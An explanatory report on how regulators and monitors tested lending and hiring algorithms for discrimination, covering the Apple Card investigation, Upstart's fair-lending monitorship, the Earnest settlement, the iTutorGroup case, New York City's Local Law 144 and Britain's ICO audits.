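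Whether the women deserve those lower limits depends on how well they repay. Suppose 8% of the men with short histories default, but only 4% of the women with short histories do. The bank is then overestimating these women's risk and lending them too little. The regression still shows no disparity, because the bank applies the same mistaken rule to everyone.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem at another online lender. Across about 80,000 personal loans, the lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that it overcharged women relative to their risk. Coots and colleagues trained a model on the lender's inputs, which overestimated women's risk. They also pointed out that if a lender's model ignores sex, a regression that controls for every input will correctly find that sex had no direct effect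 on its decisions.

If the department controlled for everything in Goldman's model, its regression was close to a check on whether the bank had used sex. Controlling for only a few clearly relevant characteristics would have made it a better test for disparate impact, because *d* could then pick up the effect of other inputs that stand in for sex. But leaving out a legitimate factor could make a fair lender look discriminatory.

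Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, argue that regressions with every available control are suited to testing claims of intentional discrimination but can hide disparate impact. They cite the scholar Ian Ayres's example of the *Griggs* case, where controlling for high school diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap in Duke Power's hiring, even though the Court had to judge the diploma requirement itself.

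Jung and colleagues suggest estimating each person's risk from all the available data, including sex or race, and then comparing people with the same risk. In the Apple Card case, this would have meant comparing the credit limits of women and men who were equally likely to repay. The department did not mention any analysis of repayments, although the first cardholders had been using their cards for well over a year by March 2021. Repayment records would still have left out rejected applicants.

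### What outsiders cannot check

The department did not publish the variables in its regression, the coefficients or their margins of error. It did not give the size of any disparity, raw or conditional, or say whether it had analysed approvals, credit limits, interest rates or all three. It described the bank's model only in general terms, listing the kinds of data Goldman used.

The department also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women. Goldman said it did not collect that information, so the department may have inferred sex from first names, as the lender in Coots and colleagues' paper did. Wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller. In the invented example, if investigators misclassified 10% of the women and 10% of the men, the raw disparity would appear to be $1,680 instead of $2,100.

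The department did not mention any search for a less discriminatory alternative, by the bank or by its own staff. Such a search belongs to the third step of a disparate-impact case, and the department's analysis ended at the first.

The 400,000 applicants in the dataset were all New Yorkers. The Heinemeier Hanssons, whose applications started the investigation, lived in a community-property state, which New York is not, so their applications were presumably not in the dataset. Goldman may well have used the same model everywhere, but the department did not say so.

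In January 2022 Sara Kingsley, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked the department for the applicants' records, including their sex, race, age, income, credit scores and limits. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the department's refusal. Its staff had not found any record containing everything she asked for, which leaves open whether they had one that recorded sex. They had found a spreadsheet with some of the information, but withheld it to protect applicants' privacy, because competitors might use it to work out Goldman's methods, and because state law keeps bank examinations confidential.

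Those are good reasons for withholding a spreadsheet that contains applicants' dates of birth, but weaker reasons for withholding the regression results. A competitor would learn little about how Goldman sets limits from the coefficient for sex, its margin of error and a list of control variables, but outside statisticians could use them to judge how demanding the test was.

### Opaque to customers, explainable to the regulator

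Hansson had called the algorithm a "black box", and for customers it was one, because Goldman had not told them why they got their limits. The law required an explanation only when the bank refused credit, and it had approved the people who first complained. But Goldman could explain its decisions when the department asked. According to Bloomberg, it had already said in November 2019 that it could identify which factors in a credit report had contributed to a decision.

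This suggests that poor customer service, more than any technical obstacle, left customers uninformed. The department criticized the bank for this and thought the pressure to launch on schedule had made it worse. Regulators later found other problems with the launch. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman to pay $89 million in total, in an order that did not concern discrimination. The violations were mishandling disputed charges and misleading customers about interest-free payments.

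By the time the department published its findings, Apple's website listed the main kinds of data behind credit decisions. The two companies had also started a programme that gives rejected applicants steps to qualify for a card. More than 70,000 people had joined, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. Neither change gives someone in Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's position the reason for her own low limit.

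The list of factors in Goldman's explanations to the department also could not be used to tell how much each factor counted, or whether together they justified a 20-fold difference. The department concluded that the decisions "appeared to be consistent" with the bank's credit policy, but a bank can consistently apply a policy that disadvantages women without good reason.

### Was the investigation enough?

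There is a reasonable case that it was. The department examined nearly 400,000 applications, and the specialist staff who analysed them had found improper practices at other lenders the previous year. Lenders may legally consider a borrower's ability to repay, so a raw gap in outcomes would not have shown that Goldman broke the law. Coots and colleagues make the same point about simple comparisons of approval rates.

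The department's head, Linda Lacewell, also gave a plausible explanation for the complaints. In a statement quoted by Banking Dive, she said that people who only use a spouse's accounts may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile. Confidentiality has benefits too, because banks may share information more willingly if they know it will stay private.

Chien and colleagues classify the case as one in which an algorithm allegedly used a protected trait explicitly. The department's evidence against that allegation is strong, but its evidence against disparate impact is much weaker. The department itself warned that income and credit history reflect past discrimination, and that a lender who considers only these can still perpetuate its effects. It treated this as a reason to modernize credit scoring and the law. But lenders already had to justify such disparities, and the department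 published nothing to show whether Goldman could have done so.

### Who carried the burden

The complainants did not have to prove anything. Once they raised the issue, Goldman carried most of the burden of production in practice, because it had to supply records, data and explanations to a regulator with the power to demand them. Black and colleagues found that lenders worry more about regulatory examinations than about private lawsuits, partly because examiners can inspect a lender without a complaint.

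The burden of persuasion stayed with the department. It closed the case because it had found no evidence of a violation, and did not require Goldman to prove that it had not committed one. Under Warren's rule, Goldman would have had to withdraw its algorithm if the evidence was inconclusive.

The department's choice of comparison also eased Goldman's burden. By comparing only applicants with equivalent credit characteristics, the department assumed that those characteristics were legitimate. If it had started from a raw disparity, the bank would have had to justify the characteristics that produced the disparity.

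## Upstart, Earnest and the search for a fairer lending model

The New York regulator did not say whether anyone had looked for a fairer version of Goldman's model. An outside law firm did look for a fairer version of Upstart's model, and it published most of its method. Upstart is an online company that arranges personal loans funded by banks and investors. Since 2014 it has used machine learning to predict who will repay, drawing on applicants' education as well as their credit records.

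In 2017 Upstart asked the CFPB for a no-action letter, a non-binding statement that the bureau does not currently plan to act against a product. In return, Upstart promised to test its model for discrimination and give the bureau the results, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title. The bureau granted the letter for three years and issued another in November 2020.

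Upstart also compared its model with a more traditional one that it had designed itself. In 2019 the bureau published the results, which it had not replicated. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants at interest rates 16% lower, and the increase in approvals was between 23% and 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

Those are real benefits if the figures are right, but they are weak evidence about disparity. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If a new model approves 27% more applicants from each group, the rates rise to 50.8% and 38.1%, and the ratio between them is still 0.75.

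### A study of three graduates

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study called "Educational Redlining". Its researchers requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college the borrower had attended. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would pay $1,724 more.

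Upstart replied that the researchers had gathered 26 quotes over two and a half months with one person's credit report, and that both the report and the model had changed in that time. It blamed these changes for about half of the price differences. The center disputed this, but even Upstart's account left the other half unexplained. Upstart also pointed out that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 imaginary applicants.

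Twenty-six quotes could not show how the model treated Black applicants in general, but they prompted several senators to ask Upstart how it used education data. The answer was more damaging than the quotes. Upstart sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average test scores of incoming students, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half.

Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also made an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, Upstart treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

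In December 2020 Upstart, the center and the civil rights organization NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the model. Upstart would open its data to the firm, which could recommend changes but not impose them.

### What the monitor tested

Upstart gave the monitor its input variables, its loan data and access to its pricing software. The monitor searched for alternatives on a copy of the model, then retrained promising ones inside Upstart's own systems to see whether the results held.

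Upstart also supplied estimates of each applicant's race and sex, the same ones it used for its own tests. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) explains that Upstart inferred sex from first names, using Social Security records and requiring a probability of at least 80%. For race, it combined surnames with addresses and split uncertain cases between groups, so an applicant with an even chance of being Black or white counted as half a person in each.

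The monitor used a stricter version of the four-fifths rule, looking for alternatives if the ratio of approval rates was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It chose the higher threshold partly because a lending model is easier to adjust than most hiring tests, and the effect of a change is easier to predict.

Unlike the regression in the Apple Card case, this test did not control for credit history or income. The monitor argued that controlling for a credit factor assumes that no fairer factor could replace it.

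Black applicants were the only group with an approval ratio below 0.90, in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The public reports don't give the exact ratio. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the gaps were below the monitor's threshold.

The figures depend on which bank the monitor chose. Upstart turns an applicant down when the interest rate it calculates is higher than any eligible bank will charge. A bank with a lower maximum rate may therefore show more disparity in refusals and less in prices. The second report used the bank with the highest maximum, so the approval gap may have been wider at other banks.

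In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem that grew out of decades of racial inequity. That may well be true, but it does not show whether a fairer model would have worked.

The monitor found no single input that seemed to stand in for race, but it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. It also assumed that Upstart could prove business necessity and went straight to searching for an alternative.

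### A fairer model that was slightly less accurate

The monitor's software tried many versions of Upstart's model, dropping different combinations of variables and adjusting the settings, and measured the accuracy and disparity of each. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two of these versions, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
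| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans that borrowers accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The error is measured on a confidential scale, so outsiders cannot tell whether 4.8 points is a lot. The monitor compared the 4.8 points with the ordinary variation in Upstart's results. Upstart splits its loan data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. With five parts, the average error had a margin of about 10 points either way. Model 2 fell within that range, so the monitor would probably have recommended it. But Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model no longer in use.

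Other tests favoured Model 2. It predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did, so it was presumably worse at predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest. The monitor also trained another alternative model on older loans. It was 8.9 points worse than its baseline on loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That suggests small gaps in testing may disappear in use, though the test was not fully independent because the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to drop.

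The profit estimates favoured Upstart, but they assumed that Upstart's predictions were correct. In the monitor's checks, Upstart's model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults. The estimates also left out rejected applicants who would have repaid.

### Why the two sides could not agree

Upstart rejected the monitor's method for comparing models. Suppose a lender's model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five parts of the data, and an alternative has errors of 485, 494, 505, 516 and 525.

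The monitor would check whether the alternative's average is within about 7 points of the lender's average of 500. The alternative averages 505, so it passes. Upstart would compare the two models on each part. The alternative is worse every time, by 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5 points. The average difference is 5, with a margin of only about 0.3, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate and fails.

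Upstart's test was better for judging which model is more accurate. Some parts of the data are harder for both models, and comparing the models part by part cancels out that shared difficulty. The monitor was asking whether the difference would matter in practice, but its range is an odd way to measure that because it shrinks as the lender runs more tests. With the 15 or more comparisons Upstart normally runs, the monitor calculated a margin of about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met.

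A worse flaw in Upstart's rule is that almost any alternative will look slightly less accurate, because Upstart had tuned its model for the lowest possible error. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warns that a lender following such a rule would rarely or never adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

A better test would be how much loss of accuracy the lender tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders keep a model in use until a standard measure of its accuracy falls by 5%, and they allow a fairer alternative the same margin. Upstart said it could not allow that margin because its investors are very sensitive to accuracy. But it generally did not update its model for an improvement of less than one point, so a loss that small could hardly matter to it.

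The law did not settle the argument. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have required only that it serve the lender's legitimate needs. The monitor knew of no court decision on comparable tests. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would have had to prove that Model 2 was good enough, so Upstart would have won if the judge could not decide whether 4.8 points mattered.

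Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It also developed its own search method but, citing the cost, planned to use it against disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

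### Why fairer models can exist

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 300 of the men and 250 of the women would repay. Each of these models makes 100 mistakes, so all three are 90% accurate:

| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 220 | 0.67 |
| B | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
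| C | 275 | 275 | 1.00 |

Model A wrongly approves 40 men and 10 women, and wrongly refuses 10 men and 40 women. Model B makes 25 mistakes of each kind in each group. Both models make 100 mistakes in total, but they distribute them differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and retraining a model with a different random starting point is often enough to produce it.

There is a limit, because a perfect model would approve 60% of the men and 50% of the women. To equalize the rates, a lender would have to refuse some men who would repay or approve some women who would not. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the fewest it can make is

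size of the smaller group × gap in repayment rates = 500 × 0.10 = 50.

A lender whose model makes 50 mistakes or more could therefore, in principle, have equal approval rates with no loss of accuracy. If its model makes only 25, the gap in approval rates can't fall below 5 percentage points without more mistakes. The frontier is a curve showing the smallest possible gap at each level of accuracy. A model some distance from it could become fairer without becoming less accurate.

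*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves a more general version of this limit, in which the two kinds of mistake can have different costs. It concludes that the limit matters only for extremely accurate models, so a lender can rarely use it as a defence. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the borrowers already knows who will repay, so a fairer set of decisions may be possible in theory even when no usable model can produce it.

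### What counts as a fairer model

A plaintiff's alternative can also look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves only the past borrowers who repaid and everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for deciding the next application. If courts judged alternatives only on existing records, plaintiffs could almost always produce one that looked better than the lender's model.

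Engineers normally check that a model hasn't just memorized its records by testing it on data they kept aside. In a lawsuit, both sides may have seen all the data, so Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller disparity. A very complex alternative to a simple model deserves more suspicion because it may have memorized the records.

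Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the fairest model is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants can efficiently find one that comes very close. Lenders might object that the fairest model is impossible to find, but that objection fails if the law requires a plaintiff's alternative to be better by some minimum amount.

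They also tried a simple search on public data about people's incomes. They retrained each model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest disparity, and checked it on fresh data. For a decision tree, the gap in selection rates fell by about 4.5 percentage points with no statistically clear loss of performance. For a logistic regression, a simpler model, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but performance suffered. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no measurable reduction.

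The version they picked was often not the fairest on the fresh data. A lender can therefore search honestly and still discard a fairer model, so discarding one is weak evidence of bad faith.

### When to stop looking

Each retraining costs money, and the returns diminish. If a lender keeps drawing models at random from the same process, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is 1 in 21 after 20 models and 1 in 61 after 60.

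Suppose improvements average 0.2 percentage points, a percentage point is worth $50,000 and training a model costs $200. After 20 models, the next one is worth 0.2/21 × $50,000, or about $476, so the lender should continue. After 60, the next one is worth about $164, so the lender should stop.

In practice, a lender does not know how large the next improvement will be. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for using the results so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected gain from training another model. The limit holds with high probability, and once it falls below the cost of training that model, the lender can show the calculation to a court as evidence that it has searched enough. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough in every case, and fewer than 10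 in several.

The certificate covers only the training process that the lender chose. Retraining 60 times with the same variables would not show what happens when some are removed, and the monitor at Upstart found Model 2 partly by dropping variables. The lender also decides how much a smaller disparity is worth, and it can justify stopping the search early by setting that value low.

### Who should search

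The lender seems the natural party to search for less discriminatory models, because it already has the data, engineers and training software, and training 60 more versions of an ordinary credit model need not cost much. In their *Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America asked the CFPB to state in writing that it expected lenders to search, as its staff had already said aloud. The bureau's 2026 rule instead removes the effects test from the federal credit regulation, leaving lenders with much less reason to search.

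Fagan distrusts defendants' searches for a fairer model and would have plaintiffs search instead, but a plaintiff may be unable to get the computing power and data she needs to build an alternative to a large commercial model.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a kind of proof that requires fewer resources. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, uses them to estimate the frontier, and extrapolates to a model as large as the defendant's. If the defendant's model is far from the frontier, a fairer one should exist. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and the amount of data used to train it. The defendant would have to supply most of this, but not the model itself.

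Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data, and it gives the plaintiff a curve rather than a model the lender could adopt. A court that wants a working alternative might not accept the curve, but it could still justify ordering the lender to search for a fairer model.

Whoever searches for a fairer model also has to decide how to measure fairness. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) criticizes the usual focus on approval rates and prices because it overlooks whether a model predicts equally well for each group. Model C in the example above approves men and women at equal rates, but it wrongly refuses 40 men and only 10 women. Upstart's monitor had a rule against alternative models that predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, but did not check Model 2 against that rule.

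On balance, it makes sense to give the lender the burden of production, by requiring it to search for fairer models and keep records, and to leave the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff, who would have access to those records. Before it sees the alternatives, the lender should also have to state how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Otherwise it can search diligently and still reject everything it finds, which is what the monitor feared at Upstart.

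### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts focused more on whether a lender had tested its models at all. On July 10, 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accuses Earnest of failing to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants.

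According to the National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had too little oversight of staff who overrode them. It also alleged that Earnest used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which led to worse results for some racial groups. Earnest had reason to know this was risky, because in 2014 a federal bank regulator barred another student lender, Sallie Mae, from using the same measure after finding that it broke the credit discrimination law.

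A state can prove failure to test much more easily than disparate impact, because investigators can ask for the test results and see whether the lender has any. But Earnest settled, so no court decided whether failing to test is unlawful by itself, or how much harm the models had done.

The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, a promise the state accepts in place of a court order. It requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025) and to report regularly to the state on its compliance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025). If another dispute arises, the state should at least have records to examine.

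### The duty to give reasons for a refusal

Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices did not give accurate reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted. Regulation B does not let a lender say only that she fell below its minimum score, though it need not explain why a factor counted against her.

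With a traditional points system, a lender can easily find the reasons for a rejection. Suppose applicants who only just qualify average 40 points for income, 30 for length of credit history and 20 for existing debt. A rejected applicant who gets 35, 12 and 15 is 5 points below average on income, 18 on credit history and 5 on debt, so the main reason for her rejection is her short credit history.

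Machine-learning models make this harder because factors interact. Suppose a model refuses people who have both a short credit history and a recent change of address, but approves people with only one of the two. Changing either fact would reverse the decision, so each could count as the whole reason. One common technique, the Shapley value, adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each, which here attributes half of the refusal to each factor. A notice that listed both would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn from it that changing one was enough.

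In a 2022 circular on such models, the CFPB said that lenders could not fail to give specific reasons because their models were too complex to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender could not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so whether either circular is still in force needs checking before anyone relies on it. Lenders owe applicants accurate reasons either way, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

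An accurate notice still gives a rejected applicant only part of the evidence she needs for a discrimination claim. It lets her correct a mistake in her credit file or challenge a plainly false reason, but it doesn't show how often the lender refuses other people like her or whether the lender ever looked for a fairer model.

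## How regulators checked hiring tools in the United States and Britain

American employers, unlike lenders, generally don't have to give a rejected applicant a reason. Wendy Pincus learned why she had been rejected by applying twice. In early 2020 she applied to iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She gave her date of birth, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later, according to the complaint described by HR Dive, she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

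The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Duane Morris' *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (2023) puts the number of qualified applicants rejected at more than 200. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay them $365,000, or about $1,800 each if 200 people shared it equally. The company denied all the allegations, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC’s first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* notes, and no court ruled on them.

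### Why the age limit was easy to prove

Pincus's two applications differed only in the date of birth she gave, so her age was the obvious explanation for the different results. This made them a much cleaner test than the loan quotes researchers collected from Upstart. Pincus also knew which fact to change, because she had given it to the company herself.

A rule that rejects people for being 55 is intentional discrimination, so the EEOC did not need selection rates or a test of whether the results were due to chance. An employer can't defend such a rule as a "reasonable factor other than age". iTutorGroup could have argued that the job required younger people, but it would have had to prove that, and it is hard to see how it could for online tutoring. The EEOC could still bring a case like this today, since it has abandoned only disparate-impact claims.

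Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) describes the case as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. However, the alleged rule hardly needs AI. It compares a date with a fixed limit, so one pair of applications could expose it.

The same test would often miss a model that merely marks older people down. Suppose a tool scores applicants out of 100, passes everyone with at least 70, and takes 3 points off older applicants. Changing their age would change the result only for people who deserve at least 70 but less than 73. If 5% of applicants are in that range, a tester needs 14 pairs of applications for an even chance of seeing any difference, and 59 pairs for a 95% chance. She would also have to change anything else that reveals her age, such as the year she graduated.

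A single pair of applications also could not show where the age limit was or how many other people it had affected. The EEOC presumably learned that from the company's records. The agency had the burden of persuasion throughout, but iTutorGroup settled before either side had to prove its case.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to produce some evidence before anyone complains. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased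 risk for employers* (2026).

The auditor's main job is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, the group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 45 of 300 Hispanic applicants and 100 of 400 white applicants, and no group does better than the white applicants, then

impact ratio for Hispanic applicants = (45/300) / (100/400) = 0.15/0.25 = 0.60

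A ratio of 0.60 is well below four-fifths, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post the figure and keep using the tool. Posting it carries a risk, because a rejected applicant could cite it as evidence of a disparity without first obtaining the employer's data.

The ratio covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor could miss that a tool rejects older or disabled people. The rule iTutorGroup allegedly used would have appeared in such an audit only as a small gap between women and men, because it rejected women from an age five years younger than men. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 5,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 99 people.

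Many tools produce scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that this measure can underestimate bias because it ignores how scores are spread within each half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, 18% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.11.

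The audit also doesn't have to show that the scores predict how well people do the job, or that the employer looked for a fairer tool.

The auditor must have no financial or other interest in the employer, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies*. But the employer chooses and hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors must use historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post a ratio that mostly reflects other companies' applicants.

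### Employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

The law does not apply to a company that bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 40% on an interview and 20% on references, because the score does not outweigh the interview. If the company raises the score's weight to 45% and lowers the interview's to 35%, it needs an audit. Few recruiters write down such weights, and an outsider could not check them even if they did. The law would be harder to avoid if the software rejected people before the interview, since the employer would be relying on the score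 alone at that stage.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over this question as "unfettered". That is a slight exaggeration, because the city can disagree and impose a penalty if it finds out that the employer uses the tool.

For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, could identify only around 20 employers in New York City that had completed and published an audit.

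These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and the law does not require it to say which. The city could fix much of this cheaply by requiring every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims that the law does not apply, why. An employer that filed no statement would then be in breach, and investigators could check the statements that were filed.

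The reports that do exist are of little use to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organizations behind the 391-employer study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them. Eightfold, the company Erin Kistler is suing, had submitted an audit form by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). An impact ratio for a large group of applicants would not show what data Eightfold held on Kistler or what score it gave her.

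### The city found one problem and the state found 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

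The department declined to investigate all 17 fully, so nobody has established how many were real violations. It had found all 32 companies through their published audits, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers in the city. The comparison doesn't cover the hundreds that had posted no audit.

Hoodline (2026) reported that the department mostly waited for complaints and received two. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

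The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The explanation about resources is fair. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. The claim about violations is much weaker, because two complaints are poor evidence that employers are obeying the law when most callers can't get through and many applicants never learn that software scored them.

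According to DLA Piper, the department failed to use its own workbook for these investigations or to consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It would not study why it received so few complaints or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

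That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Levine has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and he can issue subpoenas. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing city laws. A City Council bill reported in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement.

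With these resources, the city could catch more employers that skip the audit or do it badly. But an employer with a proper audit and an impact ratio of 0.60 would still be complying. Local Law 144 requires employers to produce one set of figures, but does not require them to persuade anyone that the tool is fair or that it works. Employers that investigate further can also keep the findings private. DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can prevent an opponent from obtaining the review.

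### Britain's audits by consent

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of AI hiring tools that had agreed to take part. It published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The tools searched databases for promising candidates, scored CVs and written answers, or assessed people by their performance in games and video interviews. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that infer emotions from video.

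The auditors read the companies' policies, interviewed their staff and examined design documents and system specifications. In *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, the barristers' chambers Cloisters called this insight into the tools unprecedented and said companies usually guard such information jealously. But the ICO describes no tests that its auditors ran on the tools themselves, so what it learned about bias depended largely on what the companies had tested.

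Many of the companies tested for bias, often using the American four-fifths rule as their minimum. But several guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The ICO concluded that these guesses were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively. Companies often made them without a lawful basis and without telling candidates.

One company, which the ICO calls Organisation A, built a large database of potential candidates from networking sites and data vendors. It guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters use those guesses to filter people in or out of search results. The company had not itself tested the search tool for bias, and the outside firm it hired had tested only with artificial data.

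The ICO would have companies ask candidates directly, for example in an optional survey after the hiring process. That produces better data on the people who reply, but many may not reply, and those who do may not be typical. The ICO may also be too quick to dismiss guesses. As in the Apple Card case, wrong guesses usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. A company that finds a large gap with guessed data therefore probably has a real problem, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that its hiring is fair.

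The audits also found a company that had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it considered the tool "at least better than random". The ICO accepted that this tool only gave recruiters indicative grades, which they could change. It said the same standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement.

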